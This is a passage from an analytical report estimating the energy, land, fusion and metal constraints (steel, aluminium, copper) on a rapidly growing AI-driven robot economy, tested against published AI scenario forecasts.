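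Some factories could do without energy storage by running only when the sun shines. Their machines would then stand idle most of the time, which slows growth considerably in Binder's model. It would probably make sense to run cheap equipment such as rock crushers only when there is sunlight and save the batteries for expensive machines.

### Land

The world uses about 32,000 TWh of electricity a year, an average of 3.7 TW. A typical large solar farm delivers about 10 watts per square metre of land, including the gaps between rows. Binder's film would deliver 40 because it covers the ground completely. The last column gives the number of doublings from 320 GW, the solar fleet's average output in 2025.

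| Multiple of today's world electricity | Area with today's solar farms | Area with Binder's film | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 370,000 km² (about Germany) | 90,000 km² | 3.5 |
| 10 | 3.7 million km² (slightly more than India) | 0.9 million km² | 6.8 |
| 100 | 37 million km² (more than Africa) | 9 million km² (about the Sahara) | 10.2 |

Losses in iron-air batteries would increase the area of film needed by about a third. At around 100 TW, between the second and third rows, the film would also need more caesium and iodine than today's known reserves contain.

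The world has enough land for the first six or seven doublings of solar capacity. With today's solar farms, generating ten times today's electricity would take 2.5% of the world's land, and deserts cover far more than that. Generating a hundred times today's electricity would take a quarter of the world's land, so builders would have to use farmland and forest or float panels on the sea.

The speed of construction could become a problem before the total area does. At the density of today's solar farms, a seventh yearly doubling would mean covering about 5,600 square kilometres a day. All the panels installed in 2025 would cover only about 8,500 square kilometres at that density.

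## Fusion power in the scenarios and in actual programmes

Fusion plays almost no part in the expansion that the scenarios depict, although a fusion plant would use far less land than a solar farm with the same output and would run through the night. The slowdown ending of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* mentions fusion once, and nothing in the story runs on it. The mention appears under the heading "2029: Transformation", just after the statement that robots become commonplace: "But also fusion power, quantum computers, and cures for many diseases."

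Taken literally, the line means that fusion is commonplace in 2029, which would require many plants. Superintelligence arrives in April 2028 in this ending, so the AI has at most 20 months to go from experiments to building them. The robot factories are running by May 2028, so another energy source must power the start of the expansion. In the race ending, the AI Futures Project depicts solar panels and mentions fusion only as a possibility, in a footnote.

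### From hot plasma to a fleet of plants

Most designs fuse two heavy forms of hydrogen, deuterium and tritium. Above about 100 million °C, the fuel is a plasma, a gas of separate nuclei and electrons, in which the nuclei collide hard enough to merge into helium. Each merger releases a fast neutron with 80% of the energy. The neutrons heat a thick layer around the plasma, called the blanket, and a coolant carries the heat to a turbine. The leading type of machine, the tokamak, holds the plasma in place with a ring-shaped magnetic field.

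News of "net energy" usually refers to the gain, Q, the fusion power divided by the heating power put into the plasma. Shankland (2026), in *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy*, notes that only the National Ignition Facility in California has passed a gain of 1. In December 2022 its lasers delivered 2.05 megajoules and the fuel released 3.15. But the lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the grid, so the facility was far from the next milestone, net electricity.

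A rough calculation shows how far apart those two milestones are. If a plant turns 40% of its heat into electricity, and half the electricity its heaters draw reaches the plasma, it needs a gain of 4 just to power the heaters. At a gain of 10, such a plant with 1,000 MW of fusion power generates 440 MW of electricity, uses 200 MW for heating and has 240 MW left for pumps, refrigeration and customers.

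Once fusion programmes achieve net electricity, they still have to build a first commercial plant and then a fleet. Fission took decades to pass the equivalent milestones. Physicists achieved the first chain reaction in 1942 and first generated electricity from fission in 1951. A small Soviet plant began supplying a grid in 1954, and world capacity reached 100 GW only in the late 1970s.

### Where the programmes stand

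| Programme | Milestone | Earlier target | Latest target or status |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITER (international, in France) | First operation | 2016 (set in 2006) | 2034 |
| ITER | Deuterium–tritium fusion | 2027 (set in 2010) | 2039 |
| Commonwealth Fusion Systems, SPARC | Gain above 1 | 2025 | 2027 |
| Commonwealth Fusion Systems, ARC | Power to the grid | Early 2030s | Early 2030s |
| Helion, Polaris | Electricity from fusion | 2024 | Running since late 2024, goal not reached by February 2026 |
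| Helion, Orion | Power for Microsoft | 2028 | 2028 |
| BEST (China) | Completion | 2027 | 2027, as of late 2025 |

ITER is a tokamak that should produce 500 MW of fusion power from 50 MW of heating, but it will generate no electricity. Its managers proposed its latest schedule in 2024. Engineers have since installed the sixth of nine modules of the reactor core almost six months early, according to World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026). They lowered the seventh into place in late November, with less than 5 cm of clearance on each side (Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift*, 2026). Xinhua's *세계 최대 '인공태양' 건설 '착착'...내년 2분기 토카막 모듈 설치 완료 예정* (2026) reports that the last two should be in by the second quarter of 2027 and that all the large core components are on site.

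About seven years still remain between ITER's last module and its first operation. *Der 1400-t-Hub war nur der Anfang* (Hochwarth, 2026) describes one remaining job, in which twelve robots have to weld the nine sectors into a single vessel without warping the steel. Mistakes at this stage are slow to fix. ITER installed its first module in 2022 and had to lift it out in 2023 for repairs.

Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS), a company that grew out of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is trying to achieve fusion power sooner with a much smaller tokamak and stronger magnets. Its test machine, SPARC, should produce 50 to 100 MW of fusion power at a gain above 10, and its first power plant, ARC, should deliver about 400 MW of electricity (World Nuclear News' *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises a further USD1 billion*, 2026). In August, Shankland, who works for CFS, wrote that SPARC would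 start operating "in coming months". He argues that SPARC has plenty of margin to reach a gain of 1 because it is designed for 10, and that reviewers worried mainly about whether CFS could build the magnets. The company has now tested 13 of the main magnets, and they perform almost identically. These tests are good evidence about the magnets, but CFS has not yet produced a plasma in SPARC.

Proctor (2026) reports in *CFS Publishes Papers Validating Physics of ARC Fusion Power Plant* that CFS has also published five peer-reviewed papers on the physics of ARC. SPARC is about two years late, but the date for ARC has not moved, so the company now has less time to apply what it learns from SPARC to ARC.

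Helion, another American company, fires two rings of plasma into each other and compresses them with a magnetic field. As the plasma expands, it pushes back on the field and drives a current directly, so the machine needs no steam turbine. In February 2026 Helion reported that Polaris, its seventh prototype, had reached 150 million °C. The company had started work on the site of Orion, a plant of at least 50 MW, in July 2025, before it had shown with Polaris that the method yields electricity.

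BEST, the leading Chinese project, is a compact tokamak in Hefei. Engineers began assembling it in May 2025, and the project aims to achieve a gain above 1 and demonstrate electricity generation around 2030. No delay is publicly known so far, though projects seldom announce delays this early.

A lack of money may explain some of the slow progress. World Nuclear News reports that CFS has raised $4 billion, about 30% of all the capital the fusion industry has raised. That puts the industry's total at roughly $13 billion, or 3% of what the world invested in solar power in 2025. A robot economy could spend far more, but ITER has cost more than the whole private industry has raised and is still the slowest project in the table.

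### What AI already speeds up

Controlling a plasma means adjusting many magnets thousands of times a second. In 2022 Google DeepMind and Swiss researchers trained an AI system in simulation to do this, then used it to hold plasmas in several shapes in a real tokamak. In October 2025 DeepMind and CFS announced that they would use similar methods on SPARC, along with a fast plasma simulator that can test many settings before the machine runs. SPARC seems well suited to such a search because, according to Shankland, it has several routes to a gain of 1, including running the magnets at their full 12.2 tesla with a calm plasma, or at a lower field with a hotter and denser one.

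AI also helps with design. In 2025 researchers at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, CFS and Oak Ridge National Laboratory trained a model to find which parts of SPARC's inner wall lie in the shadow of other parts and so escape the worst heat. The model does this in milliseconds, compared with about 30 minutes for the usual calculation. In January 2026 CFS announced that it was building a digital copy of SPARC with Nvidia and Siemens, to test changes on the copy before making them to the machine.

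These tools shorten design work and should reduce the number of experiments a team needs to find good settings. They help much less with welding a vessel or cooling a magnet. Materials tests are slow because fusion neutrons damage steel gradually and no existing facility can expose samples to them at the intensity of a power plant. Licensing may be a smaller obstacle than for fission, because American regulators decided in 2023 to treat fusion machines more like particle accelerators than fission reactors.

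### From one plant to a terawatt

Supplying a terawatt of electricity would take 2,500 plants the size of ARC. Going from one plant to 2,500 takes 11.3 doublings (log₂ 2,500), so if ARC opens in 2032 and the fleet doubles every year, it would reach a terawatt in 2043. The world's solar panels already delivered an average of 320 GW in 2025, so they are fewer than two doublings from a terawatt.

| Time per doubling | Years from first plant to 1 TW | With 50 plants in the first wave |
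|---|---|---|
| 2.7 years (fission, 1960 to the late 1970s) | 30 | 15 |
| 1 year | 11.3 | 5.6 |
| 6 months | 5.6 | 2.8 |

The last column matters because builders could start with more than one plant. A government that trusted the design could order fifty at once and skip more than five doublings. But it would first need factories for fifty sets of magnets, and any flaw in the design would affect all fifty plants. The fission figure in the first row is a rough estimate, based on growth from about 1 GW to 100 GW in eighteen years.

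### Tritium

Each fusion of deuterium and tritium releases 17.6 million electronvolts, or 2.8 × 10⁻¹² joules. A gigawatt of fusion power for a year is 3.16 × 10¹⁶ joules. Producing that much energy takes 1.1 × 10²⁸ fusions, which use 56 kilograms of tritium. If a plant delivers 40% of its fusion power as electricity, it uses 140 kilograms of tritium per gigawatt-year of electricity.

The world's stock of tritium outside weapons programmes is about 25 to 30 kilograms, most of it a by-product of Canadian fission reactors that use heavy water. That stock would run one plant the size of ARC for about six months, while a terawatt of fusion would burn 140 tonnes a year. Stockpiling tritium doesn't help much because 5.5% of it decays every year.

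Fusion plants would have to make their own tritium. When a neutron from the plasma hits an atom of lithium-6 in the surrounding blanket, the atom splits into helium and tritium. Each fusion uses one tritium atom and releases one neutron, so a plant that lost any neutrons would slowly run out of tritium. To make up for losses, designers add beryllium or lead, whose atoms can release two neutrons when one hits them. There would be enough lithium, since a terawatt of fusion would use up about 4,000 tonnes a year, less than 2% of what miners now produce.

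The breeding ratio, *b*, is the number of tritium atoms a plant makes for each one it burns. A growing fleet needs a ratio well above 1, because each new plant needs a starting stock. If that stock is *I* kilograms and every plant has a gigawatt of fusion power running all year, the fleet can grow at a continuous rate of

*r* = 56(*b* − 1)/*I* − 0.056,

where the last term is the yearly decay of the stock. The table gives the fastest doubling time this allows.

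| Starting stock per plant | Breeding ratio 1.05 | Breeding ratio 1.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 kg | 3 months | 6 weeks |
| 5 kg | 1.4 years | 8 months |
| 10 kg | 3.1 years | 1.4 years |

Published estimates of the starting stock of tritium range from under 1 kilogram to more than 10, so tritium might not slow the fleet at all, or it might rule out yearly doubling. Nobody can settle this yet, because no one has run a full breeding blanket on a fusion machine. CFS (2026) announced in July that it had become the first international partner in LIBRTI, a British programme to test tritium breeding. Helion intends to avoid the problem by fusing deuterium with helium-3, which is also very rare but which it plans to make by fusing deuterium with itself.

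### Could superintelligence compress the schedule?

The best precedent for developing fusion this quickly is the Manhattan Project, which makes a twenty-month timeline look less absurd. The first fission reactor ran at half a watt in December 1942. Twenty-two months later, engineers started up the B Reactor at Hanford, which they had designed for 250 million watts. They managed this by building at full scale while much of the science was still uncertain, and by spending whatever it took.

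Superintelligence would add several advantages. In the slowdown ending, AI systems have made "decades of design progress" by May 2028, and the special zones have waived the usual rules. The AI Futures Project suggests in a footnote that metal 3D printers might also be far more precise than today's, which would help with magnets and vessels. It also cites a claim by Nvidia's chief executive that Elon Musk built a huge data centre in about a tenth of the normal time, but takes this "with a massive grain of salt". Fast growth would also make the engineering easier, because a reactor wall, like Binder's one-year solar film, would not need to last for decades.

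CFS allows roughly five years between a gain above 1 in SPARC and power from ARC. The fivefold speed-up that the scenario assumes for converting car factories would cut this to one year, so a first plant in 2029 is conceivable if SPARC works. Building a fleet is much harder. Even if superintelligence made fusion capacity grow five times faster than fission capacity did historically, doubling about every six months, the fleet would not reach a terawatt until the early or mid-2030s. The B Reactor is also a generous comparison, since it was mostly a stack of graphite cooled by river water and made plutonium rather than electricity.

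Binder rejects fusion as the basis for rapid growth because of delays like these. He finds that solar, fossil and nuclear systems could all in principle take only days or weeks to generate as much energy as was used to build them, so fusion has no great advantage there. Fission already requires large plants that take a long time to build, and he expects fusion to be worse. He also still considers fusion speculative.

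If the materials in a fusion plant sit idle for two years on average before it starts, an economy that doubles every year could have turned them into four times as much capital. For a solar farm that takes three months, the factor is only 1.2. Helion hopes to build small machines on a factory line, which would weaken this objection considerably, although a terawatt would take 20,000 units of 50 MW.

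Fusion could matter more in the later doublings, when solar farms would run short of land, but the heat it adds to the planet would limit it too. Fusion plants supplying a hundred times today's electricity, or 370 TW, at 40% efficiency would release about 925 TW of heat. Spread over the Earth's surface, that is 1.8 watts per square metre, roughly half the effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air, and enough to warm the planet by more than 1°C. Three more doublings would raise the heat eightfold.

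## Steel and aluminium for robots and factories

A robot economy needs steel and aluminium for its power plants, factories and robots, whatever power source it uses. The robots themselves need surprisingly little of either metal. Almost all of the steel goes into the buildings and machinery that support them, and the main difficulty with aluminium is supplying the electricity to smelt it.

### The metal in a humanoid

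Full-size humanoids weigh about as much as people. Unitree, a Chinese manufacturer, says its H2 weighs about 70 kilograms and is made of aluminium, titanium alloy and engineering plastics. *Surena-V* (2025) describes a 73-kilogram robot with a frame of carbon fibre and 7075 aluminium, a strong alloy common in aircraft. The research model that Boston Dynamics tested in a Hyundai plant in 2025 was heavier, at 90 kilograms, according to The Decoder's *Boston Dynamics unveils production Atlas designed for warehouses and factory floors*.

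In *The next commodity battleground*, published by the commodities consultancy CRU, Nikolic estimates that a humanoid robot contains 17 to 25 kilograms of aluminium, 4 to 8 of copper, 4 to 8 of battery metals and 1 to 2 of rare earths. Steel, plastics and other components make up the rest, or 27 to 44 kilograms of a 70-kilogram robot. Nikolic does not give a separate figure for steel, so 44 kilograms is an upper limit for it.

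By the end of 2028, the robot economy in *AI 2027* makes 12 million robots a year. At 70 kilograms each, they would weigh 0.84 million tonnes in total, including 0.2 to 0.3 million tonnes of aluminium and at most 0.5 million tonnes of steel. The world made 73.8 million tonnes of new aluminium in 2025, according to Mysteel's *IAI* (2026), and 1,849 million tonnes of steel, according to worldsteel's *World Steel in Figures 2026* (2026). Making a year's robots would therefore use about a day and a half of the world's aluminium production and less than three hours of its steel production.

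If all 12 million were two-tonne vehicles with the make-up of a typical car, they would need roughly 14 million tonnes of steel and 3 million tonnes of aluminium. That is only 0.8% of the world's annual steel output and 4% of its aluminium output. Much larger numbers of humanoids would be manageable too. Nikolic expects factories to make 400 million a year by 2050 and calculates that these would need about 10 million tonnes of aluminium, or 14% of 2025 output.

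### Factories, machinery and power plants

Epoch AI's figure is 110 million square feet of factory space for 10 million humanoids a year, so 12 million a year would take 132 million square feet, or 12.3 million square metres. The amount of steel in a factory building varies widely. A light single-storey hall has around 50 kilograms per square metre of floor. The Empire State Building, with about 57,000 tons of steel, has around 200, which is probably more than a robot factory would need.

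The machinery inside is harder to estimate. A machining centre, which cuts metal parts automatically, weighs perhaps 5 to 10 tonnes and occupies 30 to 50 square metres including aisles, which works out to 100 to 330 kilograms per square metre. Assembly lines are lighter, so the table uses 50 to 200 kilograms per square metre.

Companies that make motors, gears and other parts need factories too. Carmakers buy roughly three-quarters of a car's value from suppliers, so the table assumes that the suppliers' plants contain three times as much steel as the assembly plants.

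Robots also need power. The H2's battery holds 0.97 kilowatt-hours and lasts about three hours, so the robot draws around 0.3 kilowatts. Heavy work might raise that to 1 kilowatt, so 12 million robots would draw 4 to 12 GW. At a capacity factor of 20%, that would take 20 to 60 GW of solar panels. Solar farms typically contain 35 to 70 kilograms of steel per kilowatt, mostly in the mounts, and 8 to 20 kilograms of aluminium, mostly in the panel frames.

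| For 12 million humanoids a year | Steel, million tonnes | Aluminium, million tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| The robots | up to 0.5 | 0.2–0.3 |
| Assembly buildings | 0.6–2.5 | little |
| Machinery in those buildings | 0.6–2.5 | little |
| Suppliers' buildings and machinery | 4–15 | little |
| Solar farms to run the robots | 0.7–4 | 0.2–1.2 |
| Total | 6–24 | 0.4–1.5 |

The robots account for less than a tenth of the steel, and most of the rest goes into factories. Although factories last for many years, an economy that doubles every year has to build as much factory space each year as it already has, so the proportions in the table hold for as long as the doubling continues.

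The threefold allowance for suppliers is the weakest number, because it uses a share of value to estimate a quantity of metal. It also accounts for more than half of the total. But even if suppliers needed ten times as much steel as the assembly plants, the total would stay below 60 million tonnes, or about 3% of world output.

The table leaves out mines and steelworks because existing ones could supply these amounts. It also leaves out the data centres that run the robots' AI and the power that the factories use. Power would account for most of the metal later in the story, when the AI Futures Project depicts solar panels covering the prairies. A million square kilometres of today's panels, with a capacity of 100 TW, would take 3.5 to 7 billion tonnes of steel (two to four years of world output) and 0.8 to 2 billion tonnes of aluminium (11 to 27 years). Builders would have to switch to steel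 frames or to something much lighter, like Binder's plastic film.

### Does a factory make its own weight in a year?

The AI Futures Project claims that a car factory makes its own weight in cars in less than a year, based on Tesla's Shanghai plant. That plant is unusually productive for its size, so the table also includes a more typical car factory and a factory that makes humanoid robots. All rows use the Empire State Building's weight per square foot as an assumed value for the factory.

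| Factory | Product per square foot per year | Time to make its own weight |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla Shanghai | 0.17 cars of two tons | 5 months |
| Typical car factory | 0.1 cars of two tons | 8 months |
| Typical car factory, average cars | 0.1 cars of 1,500 kg | 10 months |
| Humanoid factory | 0.09 robots of 70 kg | 19 years |

The claim is true for cars, even with less favourable numbers, but far from true for humanoids, because a robot takes up about as much factory floor as a car but weighs a twentieth as much. A single-storey factory might weigh only half as much per square foot as a skyscraper, which would cut the 19 years to nine or ten. Most of that weight is concrete, which is cheap and plentiful. If only the steel in the buildings and machinery counts, a humanoid factory makes its own weight in robots in one and a half to six years. Running day and night might shorten that to a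 few months to a year or so, if UBTECH's new plant can finish a robot every ten minutes.

Weight is a poor measure of a robot's economic value, since 70 kilograms of robot can do far more work than 70 kilograms of car. But the comparison shows that the car factory is weak evidence for a yearly doubling.

A car factory's weight leaves out most of the supply chain, so a rough estimate for the whole chain starts from the world's stock of steel. Worldsteel's figures add up to about 68 billion tonnes of production since 1950. If half of that is still in use, and a third of the steel in use is in factories, machinery, mines and power plants, then industry contains about 11 billion tonnes. Copying it would take all the steel the world makes in six years. Both shares are guesses, but it would be hard to justify shares low enough to bring the answer below two or three years.

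That is much slower than Binder's headline doubling time of 1.2 years, because his economy has already shifted heavily towards basic metals. A steelworks that makes 5 million tonnes a year probably contains well under a million tonnes of steel, so steelworks could supply the metal for more steelworks very quickly. A robot economy would need to build many steelworks before it could copy everything else in a year.

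### How fast steel and aluminium have grown

The table's figures for world steel output from 1950 onwards come from worldsteel. The older figures, and those for China and for aluminium before 2025, are rounded from standard historical statistics.

| | Output at start and end, million tonnes | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| World steel, 1900–1950 | 28 to 189 | 3.9% | 18 years |
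| World steel, 1950–1970 | 189 to 595 | 5.9% | 12 years |
| World steel, 1970–2000 | 595 to 850 | 1.2% | 58 years |
| World steel, 2000–2025 | 850 to 1,849 | 3.2% | 22 years |
| Chinese steel, 2000–2007 | 128 to 490 | 21% | 3.6 years |
| World aluminium, 1900–1950 | 0.007 to 1.5 | 11% | 6.5 years |
| World aluminium, 1950–2000 | 1.5 to 24.5 | 5.7% | 12 years |
| World aluminium, 2000–2025 | 24.5 to 73.8 | 4.5% | 16 years |
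| US aluminium, 1939–1943 | 0.15 to 0.83 | 54% | 1.6 years |

China's steel boom is the best precedent for building steelworks on a large scale. In seven years, its steelmakers added 360 million tonnes of yearly output, more than four times what the United States makes today. They used ordinary workers and managers, but their output took more than three times as long to double as the scenarios require.

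American aluminium production in the Second World War came closest to doubling every year. The government needed the metal for aircraft, so it paid for most of the new smelters and supplied many of them with electricity from new dams in the Pacific Northwest. But the whole increase was under 0.7 million tonnes a year, less than 1% of current world production. It took about 14 TWh of electricity a year, which the country could supply by building a few dams and rationing other users.

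Neither metal's output is growing quickly. World steel output in the first half of 2026 was 0.7% lower than a year earlier, according to S&P Global. Aluminium output grew by 3.24% in 2024 but only 1.06% in 2025, according to AlCircle's *World primary aluminium production growth hits 5-year low in 2025*. In the first ten months of 2026 it fell by 0.6%, with output in the Gulf states down 30%, according to Металлургический бюллетень's *IAI* (2026).

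These numbers are weak evidence of how fast producers could expand, because weak demand limits steel output and government policy limits Chinese aluminium output. S&P Global reports that almost all the aluminium industry's growth over two decades came from China, which has capped output at 45 million tonnes a year. China produced 44.2 million tonnes in 2025.

### Ore, coal and furnaces

Ore would not limit either metal for the first few doublings. Iron ore reserves contain about 88 billion tonnes of iron, enough for some sixty years at the present rate of use, and resources are several times larger. Reserves of bauxite, the ore of aluminium, are 29 billion tonnes and would also last more than sixty years. If use doubled every year, sixty years of reserves would last about six years, but aluminium makes up 8% of the Earth's crust, and refiners could turn to ordinary clay at a higher cost.

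Transporting the ore could become a problem sooner. Australia and Brazil mine more than half of the world's iron ore, and China imports about four-fifths of what it uses. Doubling Chinese steel output from imported ore would require another 1.2 billion tonnes a year of mining, rail and port capacity.

Steelmakers use two main methods. In the first, a blast furnace heats iron ore with coke, a fuel baked from coal. Carbon in the coke removes the oxygen from the ore, and a second furnace then blows oxygen through the molten iron to burn off the excess carbon. This method produces about 69% of steel. Most of the rest comes from electric furnaces, which melt either scrap or iron from which a gas has already removed the oxygen.

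Blast furnaces need coking coal, the kind that makes coke strong enough to hold up the ore. Each tonne of steel made this way takes roughly 0.8 tonnes of it, and today's blast furnaces use about a billion tonnes a year. Coal in general is abundant, but doubling steel output this way would require doubling the mining of coking coal. A blast furnace and its coke ovens take two to three years to build. For output to double every year, steelmakers would need three to seven furnaces under construction for every one in operation.

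Hydrogen can replace the coke, since it also removes oxygen from ore. Making the hydrogen from water and melting the iron in an electric furnace take about 3.5 MWh of electricity per tonne of steel. Steelmakers would no longer need coking coal but would depend on the power supply, as aluminium producers already do.

### The electricity to double aluminium

Aluminium bonds too strongly with oxygen for coke to remove the oxygen cheaply. Refiners first dissolve bauxite in caustic soda to extract alumina, a white powder of aluminium and oxygen. Smelters then dissolve the alumina in a molten salt at about 960°C and pass a huge current through it to separate the metal. Smelting takes roughly 15 MWh of electricity per tonne of aluminium, or 54 gigajoules. Steel takes an average of 21 gigajoules per tonne in total, mostly from coal, according to worldsteel.

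Doubling aluminium output would therefore take about 1,100 TWh a year (73.8 million tonnes × 15 MWh per tonne). The table compares this with two ways of doubling steel output.

| To double output from the 2025 level | MWh per tonne | TWh a year | Average power | Share of world electricity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aluminium | 15 | 1,100 | 126 GW | 3.5% |
| Steel, from ore with hydrogen | 3.5 | 6,500 | 740 GW | 20% |
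| Steel, from scrap (if there were enough) | 0.5 | 900 | 106 GW | 3% |

The first doubling of aluminium output would need almost ten times as much electricity as the United States added in 2026, or about twice what China added in 2025. Generating it from gas would take nearly two years of the world's gas turbine production. Generating it from solar would take around 630 GW of panels, about what the world installed in 2025, assuming a capacity factor of 20%. The frames and mounts for those panels would contain 5 to 13 million tonnes of aluminium, which the new smelters could produce in one to two months.

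Storage would be harder to provide than panels. A smelter cannot stop at sunset, because its molten salt starts to solidify after a few hours without power and can wreck the equipment. Supplying 126 GW for fourteen hours would take nearly 1,800 GWh of storage, at least five times what the world installed in 2025. Hydropower, nuclear power or coal would suit smelters better, and China used coal for most of its expansion.

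The electricity requirement then doubles with output. A third yearly doubling of aluminium would add 4,400 TWh, as much as all American power plants generate in a year. The chemistry sets a minimum of about 6 MWh per tonne, so even perfect smelters would save only enough electricity for a little over one extra doubling. Demand for aluminium might also rise faster than the number of robots, since manufacturers would use it in place of copper wherever copper ran short.

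Electricity therefore limits aluminium production much more than ore does. A robot economy could replace aluminium with steel in panel frames, buildings and most machines that don't have to be light. The world makes 25 times as much steel as aluminium. Humanoids would be among the last products to switch, but they need little metal.

### Scrap and idle steelworks

Recycling would save a great deal of energy, particularly for aluminium, which takes only about 5% as much energy to remelt as to make from ore. But metal stays in use for decades. If steel lasts 35 years on average, today's scrap dates from around 1990, when the world made 770 million tonnes of steel, or 42% of what it makes now. If production doubled every year, that share would be negligible.

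A robot economy could instead scrap things that people still use. The world has about 1.5 billion vehicles, each containing perhaps 900 kilograms of steel and 150 kilograms of aluminium. Melting them all down would yield roughly as much steel as the world produces in nine months and as much aluminium as it produces in three years. The aluminium would be useful for one or two doublings, but owners would presumably be unwilling to give up their vehicles.

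Idle steelworks are a better source in the early years. The OECD's *Global steelmaking capacity reaches new highs* reports that capacity keeps growing while steelmakers use less and less of it. About 650 million of the world's roughly 2.5 billion tonnes of annual capacity stood idle in 2025. Some of those plants are old or far from customers, and running them would still take ore and coal, but the idle capacity is at least 25 times the 6 to 24 million tonnes in the table for 12 million humanoids.

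Falling demand in China has released some of this capacity. Chinese steel use fell by 158 million tonnes, from 954 million in 2021 to 796 million in 2025. It fell by 6.9% in 2025 alone because of the property slump, according to the OECD's *Steel market and industry prospects*. Robot factories could use that steel without anyone building a new furnace. A robot economy that started at 24 million tonnes and doubled every year would outgrow all the idle capacity during its fifth doubling, so its planners would have about two years before they needed to start on new blast furnaces.

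## Copper

Copper conducts electricity better than any metal except silver, and most motors, cables and transformers depend on it. It is much rarer in the Earth's crust than iron or aluminium. Mines produced about 23 million tonnes in 2025, less than a third of the world's aluminium output. For the first few doublings, the time it takes to open new mines is a more serious problem than the amount of copper in the ground.

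### Where the copper would go

Most of the intensities below come from S&P Global's *Copper in the Age of AI* (2026). The examples mostly use quantities from the scenarios.

| Use | Copper intensity | Example | Copper, million tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid robots | 4–8 kg each | 12 million, the yearly output in *AI 2027* | 0.05–0.1 |
| Electric vehicles | 72 kg each | 12 million | 0.9 |
| Transformers | just over 1 tonne per 2.5 MW unit | 100 GW of new factories | 0.04 |
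| Grids | up to 39 tonnes per MW of added demand | 100 GW of new factories | up to 3.9 |
| Data centres | 30–40 tonnes per MW | 740 GW, Plan A's full American chip allowance in 2032 | 22–30 |
| Solar farms | 2.2 tonnes per MW of capacity | 100 TW of panels on the prairies | 220 |

Humanoid robots would add little to copper demand. Twelve million of them would use at most 0.4% of a year's mine output, compared with 4% for the same number of electric vehicles. About half the copper in a humanoid is in its motors, and most of the rest is in its wiring and battery.

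Data centres need far more copper. Those housing Plan A's American chips would contain about as much as the world now mines in a year. If that capacity doubled every 17 months, builders would install nearly 40% of it in 2032, using 9 to 11 million tonnes of copper. They could use less by omitting the backup equipment that AI data centres have for every essential part of the power supply. Cryptocurrency sites, which have no such backup, use 21 tonnes per megawatt. Optical fibre between the racks would save another 4 to 5 tonnes per megawatt.

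The figure for grids is a rough upper limit, because some of the copper it counts replaced old lines. Grids used 4.3 million tonnes of copper in 2025. If world electricity use grew by 3%, average demand rose by about 110 GW, which gives 39 tonnes per megawatt of added demand. A factory next to its own power plant would avoid most of this copper use.

Solar farms become the largest user of copper later in the story. Those on the prairies need 220 million tonnes, nearly ten years of mine output. Binder's plastic solar film, with its aluminium power lines, would need about 0.9 tonnes of copper per megawatt of average output, compared with 11 tonnes for today's solar farms at a capacity factor of 20%.

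### Whether the copper would run out

Flanagan (2026) puts world copper reserves at 980 million tonnes in *Copper*, a summary for the US Geological Survey. That is 43 years of production at the 2025 rate. Identified resources, which include the reserves, come to 1.5 billion tonnes, and geologists estimate another 3.5 billion tonnes remain undiscovered. If mining doubled every year, the reserves would run out in the sixth year, the identified resources in the seventh and all 5 billion tonnes in the eighth.

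A robot economy would have to mine poorer ore well before then. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder estimates how much poorer. He assumes that nearly all the copper ever mined, about 800 million tonnes, is still in use, so doubling the world's capital stock would mean mining another 800 million tonnes. He then uses surveys of how much copper lies at each grade to find the poorest ore that miners would have to work.

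| Size of the economy | Ore grade | Ore per tonne of copper | Mining capital per tonne of copper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 0.5% (average) | 200 tonnes | 1 |
| Twice today's | 0.37% (poorest) | 270 tonnes | 1.4 times |
| Five times | 0.25% (poorest) | 400 tonnes | 2 times |
| Ten times | 0.15% (poorest) | 670 tonnes | 3.3 times |

The last column follows from the third. At half the grade, a mine has to dig, haul and crush twice as much rock for the same copper, so it needs about twice as many trucks and mills. Mining and milling costs are therefore inversely proportional to grade. Smelting costs stay the same because the mill first turns the ore into a concentrate that is about 30% copper, whatever the original grade.

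This rule is a compromise between two empirical results. Across the whole supply chain for 34 metals, energy use rises more slowly than the rule implies, roughly with the 0.6 power of the rock processed, which would reduce the 3.3-fold rise to about twofold. For mining and milling alone, energy use rises faster than the rule implies, because poorer ore often has smaller copper grains and the mill has to grind the rock more finely.

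Copper ore grades have already fallen a long way. The average was about 2% in 1900. In South America, it fell from 1.3% in 2000 to 0.7% in 2024, according to S&P Global. To reach the ore, miners also had to move 1.8 tonnes of waste rock for every tonne of ore in 2025, up from 1.47 in 2021.

Binder's estimate is too pessimistic in some respects and too optimistic in others. He exaggerates the rise in cost by comparing today's average ore with the poorest ore of the future. S&P Global also estimates that just over 450 million tonnes of copper are now in use, far below his 800 million, because industry recovers only about half the copper in discarded products. But his method implies that an economy ten times today's size would need 7.2 billion tonnes of new copper, more than Flanagan's identified and undiscovered resources combined. With S&P's figure, the requirement falls to about 4 billion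 tonnes, which miners could supply only by finding and extracting most of the undiscovered copper.

A robot economy might need less than that, since it would mostly copy factories and power plants. In the United States, buildings account for 42% of copper use.

### The mineralogical barrier

The inverse rule stops working at very low grades. In ordinary ore, copper forms its own mineral grains. A mill grinds the rock, mixes it with water and chemicals, and blows air through the mixture so that the copper minerals stick to the bubbles and float to the top. Below a grade of about 0.1%, most copper is instead scattered as single atoms inside the crystals of common rock, and a refinery would have to dissolve the whole rock to extract it. The energy needed per tonne of copper would rise by an estimated factor of 100 to 1,000.

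The geologist Brian Skinner proposed this mineralogical barrier in 1976. He argued that scarce metals occur either in ores above the barrier or thinly spread through ordinary rock, with little in between. Iron and aluminium are common enough to have no such barrier. The barrier's exact position for copper is uncertain, but conventional milling is already difficult below about 0.2%. Binder's figure of 0.15% for a tenfold economy is below that, and he accepts that his smooth cost curve probably does not hold there.

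Until then, poorer ore would barely slow growth, because these mines account for so little of the economy's capital. Extending Binder's earlier calculation to a hundredfold rise in the capital for copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines gives growth of about 0.63 a year instead of 0.79, and a thousandfold rise gives about 0.23. These figures assume that capital rises in proportion to energy, which is only a guess, but they suggest that mining beyond the barrier could slow growth severely. An economy that doubles every year would have little warning, because it would grow from five to ten times its present size in a single year.

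### Aluminium instead of copper

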